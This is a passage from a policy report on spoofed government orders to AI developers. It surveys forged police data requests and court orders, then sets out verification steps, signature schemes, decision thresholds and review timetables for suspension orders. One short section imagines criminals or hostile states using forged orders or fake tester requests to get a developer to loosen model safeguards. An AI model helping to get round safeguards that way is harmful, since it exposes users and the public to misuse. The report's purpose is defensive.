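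- Also in 2025, the American internet provider Charter Communications gave a supposed Florida police officer a gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address within minutes. Jacobs, in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, relays Wired's account, which draws on a member of the group responsible. He claimed that the group had made as many as 500 such requests, a figure nobody has confirmed.
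- In September 2026 the London-based financial company Revolut admitted giving fraudsters customers' personal records. The notice to customers listed copies of passports and driving licences, and the company said that selfies, account statements and transaction histories might have gone too, according to Zorz (2026), in *What we know about the Revolut data breach so far*. A cryptocurrency investigator publicised the notice, and Revolut confirmed the incident on September 12.

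The Revolut fraud was small but targeted. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reports that the victims seem to have been wealthy people, many of them in the cryptocurrency business, and that the perpetrators demanded payment for not releasing the data. Images the perpetrators posted suggest they used an Italian government email address, though Revolut hasn't named the agency.

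In most of these cases the public learned of the fraud from journalists, prosecutors or the criminals themselves. A company that never realises it has been fooled cannot report the fraud, so more frauds have probably succeeded than are publicly known.

### Court orders that no court issued

In 2016 Google received what looked like a Florida court judgment declaring a news article libellous, and removed the article from its search results. The case number belonged to a different lawsuit, and the company named in the judgment had never sued the reporter.

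*Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (Volokh, 2021) reports more than 90 apparent forgeries sent to Google and other companies. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, found them using Lumen, a database that held about eleven million takedown notices, according to Harvard Law School. The article's introduction, reprinted in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles* on The Volokh Conspiracy, attributes some of the forgeries to firms paid to improve their clients' reputations. At least one forger, Lichterman, was prosecuted and pleaded guilty.

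These forgeries are a closer precedent for a false suspension order than the data frauds are, because the forgers wanted a company to withdraw something. They also show that checking works. Volokh thinks Google spotted most of the forgeries, since it seems to compare most orders with court records, many of which are online. A developer has much more reason to check than Google does, because it would immediately lose money and annoy its customers by suspending its best model, while Google loses almost nothing by removing one page.

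Secret orders are harder to check. Volokh notes that a company asking a court about a sealed order may learn only that the file is sealed. Is-informed letters are also hard to check. When Anthropic received the June letter, a duty officer could not have looked it up in any public record.

### Why companies comply

The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and large companies also receive requests from abroad. Apple received 1,162 emergency requests from 29 countries in the second half of 2020, a count that NewsNation's *Apple, Meta turned over user data to hackers* cites without the dates. A criminal needs only one agency with a weak password to send a forged request, and no employee can know what a genuine letter from each agency looks like.

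Knowing an officer's name and position isn't good evidence of identity either. *Over 100,000 UK Police and staff have personal data leaked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attack on a British police legal database in August. *FBI Hackers Say They Won't Publish Massive Trove of FBI Employee Data* (Cox, 2026) reports that the following month, a group that had stolen data on "all FBI employees" promised not to publish it. A phone call can be just as misleading. In *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), the FBI warns that callers often fake an agency's real number and use its employees' names. It received nearly 61,000 complaints about impersonation scams between January 2025 and July 2026. Those scams target individuals, but a fake caller ID would look equally convincing to a duty officer.

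Urgency then discourages the employee from checking. Fake requests often claim that someone will die or be badly hurt unless the company answers at once. Delaying a real request may contribute to a death, and an employee who obeys a fake one may never find out. The FBI's 2024 notice advises staff to look for altered signatures and logos, and for cited laws that don't match the sender's country. These checks will catch a careless forger, but not someone who has taken over a real mailbox and attached a convincing document.

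The law also limits a provider's liability when it is fooled. The US Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. A provider that relies in good faith on a warrant, an order or this emergency exception has a defence if it is sued. Without this protection, some companies would probably refuse genuine requests about kidnappings. But the protection leaves users to bear most of the harm from a mistake, though they had no part in the decision.

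There is also no worldwide register of who may request data. The EU's register covers only orders to remove terrorist content, so a company that receives data requests from dozens of countries has to build its own list. A portal like Google's is one way to do so, but it helps only if the company checks each new account properly, and the fake account in 2025 got through.

### An invented sender, a stolen account and a dishonest official

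Different frauds need different defences. No court issued the Florida judgment, and a forged subpoena may name an officer who doesn't exist. A company can expose an invented sender by looking up the case or the officer in records the forger doesn't control.

A stolen account is harder to detect because the message comes from the government's own system. The request to Revolut came from an unauthorised account on a genuine government domain and passed the usual email authentication checks, according to International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026). Those checks verify the sending domain but can't show who wrote the message. The FBI's 2024 notice recommends contacting both the sender and the originating authority when a request looks suspicious. Replying to the sender is useless if a thief is reading the mailbox, so the company needs to confirm the request with the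 authority through an independent-channel check.

That check fails if a real official lies. In July 2026, a federal judge sentenced David Rodriguez, a former Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy, to a year in prison. The Justice Department's *Ex-L.A. County Sheriff’s Deputy Sentenced to One Year in Prison* says Rodriguez got a warrant by telling a state judge that he needed to track a robbery suspect's phone. The phone belonged to the estranged husband of a private client who was going through a divorce. An earlier department release said deputies and others used information from the warrant to harass and threaten the victim.

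A phone company that called the sheriff's department would have learned that Rodriguez was a deputy, and the court would have confirmed the warrant. A second approver didn't help, because the judge had only Rodriguez's account of the facts. Volokh found a similar weakness in more than 30 libel cases where the defendant apparently didn't exist. Somebody filed an admission in the invented defendant's name, and a judge signed a genuine order. The best protection against this kind of fraud is an approver who can see some evidence independently, followed by an audit and, where possible, notice to the person affected.

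Some officials misuse access they already have, without having to persuade a judge. Techdirt's *US Marshal Indicted For Abusing Access To Cell Location Data* (2022) describes a marshal accused of looking up people's locations for personal reasons. Officials can also exceed their authority without being dishonest. June's 90-minute demand to Anthropic came from genuine officials who apparently cited no legal power, so confirming their identity would not have exposed the problem.

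### Who would try to deceive an AI developer

A false data demand is the most likely of these frauds. People discuss their health, legal troubles and unpublished work with chatbots, so their conversations would be valuable to an extortionist, an abusive former partner or a foreign intelligence service looking for dissidents. Criminals who already sell data from phone and social media companies could get these conversations by much the same methods. OpenAI disclosed data in response to few emergency requests in late 2025, which suggests that its staff are selective, but they may still miss a good forgery.

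A false order to relax safeguards could do far more damage. A criminal or a hostile state might want a model to write attack code that its classifiers normally block, and could demand secrecy by citing a secret operation. But the request would look strange. Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions even when a real Defense Secretary threatened the company, so an unexpected email is unlikely to succeed.

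An impostor might do better by posing as a government tester than by forging an emergency order. Anthropic's staff now expect to work with government evaluators, so a request to add another tester's account would seem routine. The developer should check a request for special access as carefully as a formal order, even if nobody calls it an emergency.

Someone who sends a false suspension order mainly gains time. Organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, so an intruder might want the model offline while attacking one of them. A trader could bet against the shares of a company that depends on the model. A rival developer would gain customers, but its employees would risk prison for a few hours' advantage. Activists and pranksters might send a false order without any financial motive.

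An attacker might not need to contact the developer. In October 2026 an American court sentenced Ahmad Umar Agha, a Syrian hacker who supported the Assad regime, to 42 months in prison. Otto (2026), in *Syrian hacker who served Assad regime gets 42 months in US prison*, notes that Agha is best known for a false report, posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, that a bombing at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell sharply for a few minutes.

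Someone who took over an official's account could similarly announce that a model was suspended. Customers and cloud resellers might stop using it before anyone corrected the message. They couldn't safely assume a social media post was fake, because Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic in such posts in February.

### What is known about false suspension orders

There is no publicly known case of a spoofed order to suspend an AI model or loosen its safeguards. None of the data frauds reported so far seems to have involved chatbot conversations. The risk of spoofed orders to AI developers is inferred from fraudulent police data requests and forged court orders.

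No forged order to an AI developer is publicly known, and one has probably never shut down a major model, since millions of users would have noticed and demanded an explanation. Failed attempts are much harder to rule out, because a developer that recognised a false order might keep quiet about it. Forgers have also had little to imitate, since the June order was the first of its kind.

A forged suspension order is easier to catch than a forged data request. Very few offices could plausibly issue one, so a developer can collect their contact details in advance. The supposed issuer would also probably hear about the suspension within hours and deny having ordered it, whereas a user whose conversations went to an impostor may not find out until a blackmail message arrives.

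Emergency orders are so rare that a duty officer may never have seen a genuine one. The real events of June 12 looked a lot like a scam, with a vague threat by phone, a very short deadline and a menacing letter late on a Friday. An employee trained to reject anything with those features would have delayed a real order. Bloomberg has since quoted the letter at length, so a forger could copy its wording.

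A forger who can't fool the developer may try another company. The gang that failed to deceive the gaming platform then tried one of its vendors, and a forger could send a cloud company that resells Claude a false order to suspend it. Employees there may not know whether Anthropic has been talking to the government that day, so they should call Anthropic as well as the office named in the order.

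## Checking an order and acting on it in the first hours

In the United States, a government office checks requests to shut down mobile phone networks before passing them to the carriers. AI developers have no equivalent office, so they have to tell genuine orders from false ones themselves, usually under a deadline. The process for mobile networks is the closest precedent for how to do this, although much of it is secret.

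### How carriers check a shutdown request

After the London bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels because they feared similar attacks, without warning the carriers or the public. NSTAC, an industry-led committee that advises the president on telecommunications, described the ensuing disorder in *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*. It recommended a single process that would give carriers "Government-authenticated decisions". The government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 in March 2006.

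Under this procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the operations centre at the Department of Homeland Security decides to request a shutdown, which can cover one tunnel or a whole city. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a joint government and industry office in the same department. The Center authenticates the request, asks the official a fixed list of questions, and notifies the carriers in the area. Once the Center determines the shutdown is no longer needed, it uses a similar process to restore service.

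The department refused to release the questions in 2013, but its court papers give some idea of them. One of its officials, James Holzer, explains in a declaration in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2014) that the procedure verifies the facts behind a request and makes officials consider hazards, such as people being unable to call 911. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) calls the questions "authentication questions". The center therefore seems to check both who is asking and whether they have a good reason.

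A carrier benefits because it only has to recognise one caller and doesn't need to know what a genuine letter from each of fifty states looks like. But an impostor who fools the centre, or convincingly imitates it, can reach every carrier at once. When the request comes from Homeland Security's own operations centre, the same department makes and authenticates it. Holzer calls the process "voluntary", so it is closer to a well-authenticated informal request than to an emergency order.

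NSTAC published the main steps of the procedure in its 2006–2007 review, and a lawsuit later revealed more details. In August 2011, transit officials in San Francisco cut mobile service in four stations for three hours during a protest over a police killing. The following year, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked Homeland Security for Procedure 303. The department replied that it could not find the document, but later located it in the coordinating center's files and explained that one office had confused the request with a similar one.

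The first version the Department of Homeland Security released contained one explanatory sentence, some headings and the title of an appendix, according to the appeals court opinion attached to EPIC's *Petition of the Electronic Privacy Information Center for Rehearing En Banc* (2015). A judge had ordered full disclosure, but the appeals court reversed the order in February 2015. The department then released a second version with fewer redactions. The judge read the full text and did not order any further disclosure, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*.

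The department's main argument for secrecy was that outsiders could learn the verification methods and impersonate officials. That worry is fair if the check depends on knowing the right answers or names, but such a check is weak because a procedure that state officials and carriers all have to use is difficult to keep secret. If the check uses digital signatures instead, someone who has read the whole procedure still can't sign an order without the key. Governments and AI developers could therefore publish most of their procedure and keep only staff names and phone numbers private.

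The San Francisco case also shows that a checking procedure can't restrain officials who are able to cut a service themselves. The accounts in the lawsuit describe transit officials doing this, and don't mention any request to the coordinating center. The same limit would matter for an AI model that a government agency hosts on its own computers.

### Eight steps for the developer

A developer could handle an order in this sequence:

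1. **Receive it at one contact point.** Someone staffs it at all hours, and the government has its address. Any other employee who gets a demand, including the chief executive, forwards it there.
2. **Record the time.** The duty officer notes when and how the order arrived, and saves the original message with its attachments.
3. **Confirm it through an independent channel.** The duty officer calls the issuing authority on a number the company already had.
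4. **Verify the signature and the signer's authority.** Software tests the signature, and the duty officer looks up whether that office can give this kind of order.
5. **Get a second employee's approval.** This person reads the order itself and the results of the checks.
6. **Obtain legal review.** A lawyer identifies the legal power, what the order covers, and whether the company could undo its compliance.
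7. **Act.** Engineers do what the order covers and test the result from outside the company.
8. **Acknowledge.** The duty officer tells the authority what the company did and when, using contact details already on file.

A demand made only by phone, like the first one Anthropic reportedly received on June 12, doesn't pass the first two steps until the caller puts it in writing. The duty officer can take notes, hang up and call the authority back, which delays a genuine official by a few minutes.

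The confirmation call works better if the duty officer asks an open question, such as "What have you sent us today?", because the person who answers then has to supply the order number and the name of the model. If the officer asks "Did you send us order 41?", a busy or dishonest person may just say yes. The officer should also speak to somebody other than the signatory, because a thief who has taken over the signatory's email may control the phone as well. Some orders will be secret even within the authority, so the company should have the number of at least one official who would know about them.

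Requiring a second employee's approval protects the company if the first has been deceived, bribed or worn down by a shouting caller. This works only if the second employee can refuse without being punished and reads the original order, since someone who reads only a summary is mostly checking what the first employee wrote.

The acknowledgement is also a final check. If the order is forged, the real authority will receive a message about an order it never gave and will probably call within minutes.

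### Signatures, keys and old orders

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The issuing authority keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign an order, the authority's software reduces the text to a short number called a hash, then uses the private key to compute a signature from that number. The developer's software computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If anyone has changed even a comma, the hash will differ and the test will fail.

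A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but not who that person was. A key stored on an official's laptop is only as safe as the laptop, so the authority should keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it, preferably one that two officials have to unlock together.

The developer also needs to know whose public key it is using. A forger can create a pair of keys in seconds, sign a false order with one and attach the other, and the signature will pass the test. The developer should ignore any key that comes with an order and take it from a *key register*, a list of each authority's current public key and the kinds of order that key may sign. For example, a key for requesting user records should not validate a suspension order. Ideally, whoever runs the register would be independent of the authorities in it, so that a thief inside one of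 them couldn't add a new key.

When an authority discovers that somebody has stolen its key, the key is *revoked*, meaning that the register lists it as invalid from a particular time. The developer has to check the register for every order, because a copy saved last month won't show a key revoked yesterday. Revocation doesn't protect against orders that a thief sends before anyone notices the theft, which is the best reason to keep confirming orders by phone even when the signature is valid.

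Someone who steals the authority's signing key could backdate a forged order to get around the key's revocation. To prevent this, the authority can send each order's hash to a separate timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. The developer then rejects any order with a timestamp later than the revocation. Genuine orders from before the theft remain valid.

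Someone can also reuse a genuine order. Suppose the order restricting file uploads in Heron, Larkspur AI's fictional model, expired on March 17, and in April a stranger who kept a copy sends it again. The signature is still valid because the text hasn't changed. Larkspur can detect the reuse if every order includes a serial number, an issue time, an expiry time and the recipient's name, all covered by the signature. Its software can then reject any order that has expired or whose number it has already processed. The recipient's name lets other developers reject an order that was meant for Larkspur. If an authority numbers its orders to each developer consecutively, a developer that receives order 43 right after order 41 can also tell that order 42 is missing.

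A new register should use signatures designed to resist quantum computers and be able to replace one signature scheme with another, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends. However, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the November lattice results do not break the current standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in those standards.

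None of this helps until governments sign their orders. A developer can't safely ignore a lawful order because it has no digital signature, unless the law allows it. For now, the fourth step will often mean looking up the official and the legal power, and the developer will have to rely mainly on the phone call.

### How much a passed check proves

Suppose Larkspur receives ten forged orders for every genuine one, and a check passes 99% of genuine orders and 1% of forged ones. Nobody knows the real ratio, so these figures are chosen for easy arithmetic.

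If 100 of 1,100 orders are genuine and the other 1,000 are forged, an order has about a 9% chance of being genuine before any check. A check that is 99% accurate passes 99 of the genuine orders and 10 of the forged ones, so an order that passes has a 99/109, or about 91%, chance of being genuine. That is lower than most people would guess from the check's accuracy.

A second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, would pass about 98 of those 99 genuine orders and an average of 0.1 forged ones. An order that passes both checks has about a 99.9% chance of being genuine. However, roughly two of the 100 genuine orders would fail at least one check, so a failed check should lead to another phone call before anyone dismisses the order as a fake.

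The calculation depends heavily on the two checks being independent. Suppose one forged order in ten comes from a thief who controls an official's account. The account unlocks the authority's signing key and can also change the phone number in the directory that Larkspur uses, so the thief passes both checks every time. About 100 of the 1,000 forged orders then get through along with the 98 genuine ones, and the chance that an order that passes both checks is genuine falls to about 50%.

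| Forged orders per genuine one | Genuine after one check | Genuine after two independent checks | Genuine after two checks, if a stolen account behind one forgery in ten defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% | 91% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 9% |

A third check would add nothing if the same account could pass it, so Larkspur would do better to separate the two checks it has. For example, the signing key could be kept in a locked device, and the phone number could belong to a different office and be changed only after a visit in person. For any pair of checks, the company should ask what a criminal would have to steal to pass both, because two checks that one stolen password can pass are no safer than one.

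### Suspending a model while still checking

A developer can suspend a model before finishing every check, then restore access if the order proves false. Whether this makes sense depends on how much harm would come from suspending the model on a false order, compared with delaying compliance with a genuine one.

Let *p* be the chance that the order is genuine. Let *F* be the hourly cost of suspending the model because of a false order, and *D* the hourly cost of delaying a genuine one. For each hour that the checks continue:

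- suspending the model costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the cost arises only if the order is false;
- leaving it running costs *pD* on average, because that cost arises only if the order is genuine.

Suspending is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. Rearranging gives:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

Suppose a false shutdown costs $2 million an hour and delaying a genuine order costs $500,000 an hour. The threshold for suspending Heron is then 2/2.5, or 80%. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that the order is genuine is 9% when it arrives and 91% after one passed check, so Larkspur would keep Heron running at first and suspend it after that check. If a false shutdown cost twenty times as much as the delay, the threshold would be about 95%, and Larkspur would wait for the second check.

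If the delay did twenty times as much harm as a false shutdown, the threshold would be below 5%. Larkspur should then suspend Heron on receiving any order, even though nine in ten are forged, because the 10% chance that the order is genuine is above the threshold. This looks absurd, but an hour without a chatbot does little harm by comparison if the danger really is that great.

It also encourages forgers to describe the most frightening danger they can think of. The duty officer should therefore not take *D* from the message. The company can agree on rough figures with the government in advance, such as one for a model that helps with ordinary hacking and a higher one for a model that helps with biological weapons. It can then use the higher figure only if it has some evidence of its own. A low threshold will also attract more forgeries once people learn that any alarming email takes the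 model offline, and every extra forgery lowers *p* for the next order.

*F* should include the harm to users, who may lose more than the developer does. The developer will be tempted to exaggerate *F*, because most of the revenue in it is the developer's own, while most of the harm in *D* falls on other people. The formula covers harm but not legality, so a company that sensibly spends twenty minutes checking may still have broken an order that took effect immediately. A statute could deal with this by allowing a short period, perhaps 30 minutes, in which a developer that is actively checking an order can't be penalised for delay.

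### Why the rule fails for irreversible acts

The rule assumes that the damage from a mistake stops when the developer discovers it. That is roughly true of suspending a model but not of handing over conversations or weights.

To include this, let *K* be the damage that remains even if the developer corrects itself, and *t* the number of hours the checks will take. Acting before the checks finish is better only when:

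*p* > (*K* + *Ft*) / (*K* + *Ft* + *Dt*)

If *K* is zero, *t* cancels out and the original rule returns. For a data handover, *K* accounts for nearly all the damage. Suppose giving a user's conversations to an impostor would do $20 million of damage, *F* is zero, delay costs $500,000 an hour, and the checks take half an hour. The threshold is then 20/20.25, or almost 99%. If the checks take only ten minutes, it rises to about 99.6%, because skipping them saves even less.

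*K* is also usually impossible to estimate with any confidence. The loss falls on a person who had no say in the decision, and money cannot undo a dissident's arrest by a foreign government. A duty officer should not have to put a figure on such a loss in the middle of the night. A fixed rule that the developer completes every check and the legal review before it hands over data, releases weights or switches off a safeguard is safer.

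The difficult exception is an emergency data request about someone in immediate danger, where *D* may be the loss of a life. Even then, the company can usually shorten *t* instead of skipping the checks, for instance by having two employees make the phone calls at the same time.

The original rule can also give the wrong answer for some suspensions. If a power company's control room depends on Heron, most of the harm may come in the first few minutes, and some of it may be permanent. That harm should be counted in *K*. The developer could also suspend the model for the general public first and keep it running for such customers until the checks are complete.

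### Blocking some users

Once Larkspur decides to obey a suspension order, it has to work out whom to cut off. If the order covers one country, the usual method is to block internet addresses registered there and accounts with a billing address there. This stops most ordinary users, but not someone who uses software that makes their connection appear to come from elsewhere.

Nationality is much harder to check, because developers don't normally ask for it. Checking passports would take weeks and leave the company holding millions of identity documents that thieves might try to steal. If a model had 100 million foreign users, even a method that caught 99% of them would leave a million with access. A developer facing criminal penalties for each failure will sensibly switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

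Business accounts add another difficulty because the developer sees one customer and can't tell whether an American or a French engineer is behind a particular request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, points out that staff may reach a model indirectly through internal tools, autonomous agents or any system that sends requests to it automatically. Only the customer could sort its staff by nationality, and it might then have to exclude some of them from work they share with colleagues. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), warned that a blunt restriction could split teams, slow software patching and "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

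### Falling back to an older model

Most customers would rather have a slightly worse model than none. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available. Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute. Fable 5 last answered just before 9:58 pm Eastern time. The next request returned an error message that recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to an explanation.

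The developer could instead send requests to the older model automatically. This keeps customers' software working, but some customers may not realise that a different model is answering. That hardly matters for a travel website, but a hospital that has tested one model for summarising patients' notes might prefer an error to answers from a model it hasn't tested. Greenberg Traurig notes that a change of model may require a company to review its validation procedures, data restrictions and promises to its own customers. The developer should let each business customer choose between an error and a substitute at sign-up, and should tell users whenever it substitutes a model.

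The developer also has to make sure that the older model can handle the extra traffic and doesn't have the same problem. If the dangerous technique works on the older model too, switching to it complies with an order that names only the newer model, but the danger remains. Larkspur should tell the authority if it discovers this, even though doing so may lead to a second order.

### Resellers and forgotten routes

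Customers can usually reach a model under several names and by several routes. Their software may request "Heron", a dated version of it, or an alias such as "latest" that points to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still leads to a suspended model, and to find out whether managed services or secondary platforms are still passing requests to it. Developers need a list of these names and routes for their own systems. They need to prepare it before an order arrives, because the work is tedious and nearly impossible to do well in an hour.

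Cloud resellers need their own confirmation, because an urgent message from Larkspur telling them to cut off Heron could also be forged. Larkspur should sign the message and give it a serial number, and the reseller should call back on a phone number it already has. If three resellers each take 20 minutes to check and Larkspur contacts them one after another, the last will still be selling access about an hour later, so Larkspur has to contact them all at once. Larkspur can save time by warning them that an order is under review while it finishes its own checks, unless the order is secret.

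### Keeping defenders and testers connected

A suspension also cuts off people who are using the model to reduce the danger. Gloster told Bloomberg Government that many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers learn to make full use of such models. In a letter that weekend, technology and security executives complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories had a commercial interest in keeping the models, but a suspension does leave attackers who use other models unaffected.

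A developer can't exempt these users itself without disobeying the order, but it can have a list ready for the official to approve, naming each organisation, the people who need access, and the systems they protect. In June, the Commerce Department took two weeks to approve an exemption for more than a hundred institutions. A list agreed in advance might have cut that to a day or two. Exempt accounts are more valuable to steal, so the list should be short and the people on it should log in with a physical security key.

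Safety testers have an even stronger claim. Engineers have to run the model to reproduce the reported fault and test whether a repair works, and government evaluators have to run it to decide whether the order should end. An order that stops both groups will tend to last longer than it needs to. Larkspur can offer to keep one copy running on an isolated system with no customer access, and to record everything the testers do with it.

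### Rehearsing the procedure

Even careful people will get some of this wrong the first time. If each of the eight steps had an independent 95% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Practicing the procedure is the easiest way to improve those odds.

A useful rehearsal begins with an unannounced test order, sometimes at night or on a holiday. Larkspur can go through all the checks, then suspend the model on a small group of test accounts, including one at each reseller. An outside script like Willison's will show when each route closes. Some rehearsals should use a forged order so that staff get used to refusing. Every rehearsal should include restoring access, which can also fail. The issuing authority should take part, because the phone numbers on the contact list may be out of date. Homeland Security periodically updates the names and numbers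 in Procedure 303 for the same reason.

The main danger is mistaking a drill for a real event, or the reverse. An attacker could label a real intrusion an "exercise", or staff could assume that a genuine order is only a test. Test orders should use a separate signing key that the live systems reject, and the duty officer should treat any order as real until the check through an independent channel shows otherwise.

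### A 90-minute timetable

Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to the government's phone call in June. The timetable below allows the same time to respond to a written suspension order, and is meant for a duty officer who has a deputy, a lawyer and an engineer on call.

| Minutes | Step | Signs that it has failed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Receive the order; record the time and route | It went to another employee, or exists only as a phone call | Keep the original arrival time; ask for the order in writing |
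| 5–15 | Call the issuing authority | Nobody answers, or the only number available is in the order | Try the second number on file, then the department above the authority |
| 5–15 | Verify the signature, serial number and signer's authority | The key is revoked, the number has appeared before, or the register is offline | Suspect a forgery in the first two cases; in the third, confirm with two different officials |
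| 15–25 | Second employee approves | The deputy has read only a summary, or can't explain why the checks passed | Start again with the original documents, or call another approver |
| 25 | Decide whether to suspend while the review continues | People are arguing about *F* and *D* | Use the figures agreed in advance |
| 25–45 | Legal review | The lawyer can't find the legal power, or the lawyer and the engineer describe the order's scope differently | Put the question to the authority in writing; prepare the part that is clear |
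| 45–80 | Suspend the model and notify resellers and customers | An outside test account still gets answers | Look for aliases, resellers and agents that are still running |
| 80–90 | Acknowledge the order; request exemptions | The authority doesn't recognise the order | Restore access, preserve the evidence and report the forgery |

The call and the signature check run at the same time because different people can do them. The duty officer should also wake the lawyer and the engineer in the first five minutes, though they have nothing to decide until later. If the deadline is only 30 minutes, Larkspur can suspend the model after the second approval and let the lawyer finish the review afterwards, because it can restore access if the lawyer finds a problem. It can't take back data it has handed over, so if an order demands data within 30 minutes, Larkspur should preserve the records, tell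 the authority that it has done so, and explain in writing how much longer the review will take.

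## Having orders reviewed and challenged

A developer that obeys an order first and disputes it afterwards needs someone independent to hear the dispute soon. Legislators can require review before an order takes effect, require it within a few days afterwards, or leave it to an ordinary lawsuit that somebody has to start. The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so a three-week review would have finished too late to affect them.

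### How long each kind of review takes

Britain normally requires approval before an agency intercepts communications. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016), a minister decides to issue a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons.

In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant alone. Section 24, in the Act's part on *Lawful interception of communications*, gives a Commissioner until the end of the third working day after it is issued to approve or refuse it. A refusal ends the warrant. The minister can't renew it and, unlike with an ordinary warrant, can't ask the head of the Commissioners to reconsider the refusal. Whatever the agency did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful. A similar rule would suit a suspension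 order better than an order to hand over data, because nobody can reverse a handover.

Because the Act counts working days, a warrant issued on a Friday evening can run until the following Wednesday night. In 2020, temporary pandemic regulations extended the limit from the third working day to the ninth.

The EU's one-hour removal orders for terrorist content get a similarly quick review, but only when the company is based in a different country from the authority issuing the order. Under Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), the issuing authority sends a copy of the order to its counterpart in the company's country. The counterpart may review whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights, and must do so if the company or the user complains within 48 hours. In either case, it has 72 hours to decide. If it finds a violation, the order loses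 its effect and the company puts the material back, unless the company's own rules forbid it.

A complaint can take until five days after the order to resolve. The user's right to complain is worth copying, but the reviewer may be a police force or a regulator instead of a court, and a German order to a German company doesn't get this review.

Under American surveillance law, it is up to the company to object to an order. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad, lets the government send a provider a "directive" that requires immediate help. The provider can challenge the directive by petitioning a special court that sits in secret. According to the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1881a*, a judge must conduct an initial review within five days of receiving the petition and normally rule within 30. The directive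 stays in force unless the judge changes it.

A provider can also refuse an order and wait for the government to go to court. The penalty in these cases is for contempt of court, so it applies only once a judge has ordered the provider to comply. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties before any judge had seen it. Yahoo refused in 2007 under an earlier version of the law, and lost. The public could not read the trial-level opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* (2014), until seven years later, and then only with parts blacked out.

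Companies occasionally win when they challenge orders in the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 2022 a provider whose name is still secret argued that an order covered some services that weren't legally communication services. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed and narrowed the order, and a review court upheld his decision in 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) mentions written arguments from both sides.

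Ordinary lawsuits take much longer. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and got a full ruling in late August (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A judge can temporarily block a measure sooner with a preliminary injunction, but only if the plaintiff seems likely to win. The table applies each timetable to an order that arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, as Anthropic's did.

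| Kind of review | Who starts it | Decision due |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary British warrant | Automatic | Before the order takes effect |
| Urgent British warrant | Automatic | June 17 |
| EU cross-border check | The home authority, the company or the user | June 17 at the latest |
| US surveillance court | The company, if it petitions the same day | About July 12 |
| US lawsuit, at the pace of the Pentagon case | Anyone with standing | November |

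Commerce lifted the last controls on June 30, before either American timetable would have produced a decision.

### Why export-control orders are hard to contest

People who sue a US agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. It lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or exceeds the agency's powers, and it requires public notice and comment for most new rules. But under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review don't apply to functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act. The two exceptions both concern penalties, so a company can get a formal hearing if Commerce fines it for disobeying an order, but not if it obeys.

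A plaintiff's two remaining options are to argue that the order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers.

An ultra vires claim is very hard to win. In July 2020 Commerce accused Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List of foreign firms that generally can't receive American exports. The company denied the accusation and sued, pointing out that the policy goals cited in the statute's section on the list don't include human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) wrote the opinion rejecting its request for an injunction. He quoted an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. To win, a plaintiff must show that the agency violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the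 statute, and an ordinary legal mistake isn't enough.

The court also gave officials extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security. It doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could ever count as ultra vires (beyond its legal authority), and it refused to examine the facts behind the listing. The ruling came two years after the listing and decided only whether to grant temporary relief. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, another appeals court likewise held that Congress had barred judicial review of the export rules at issue.

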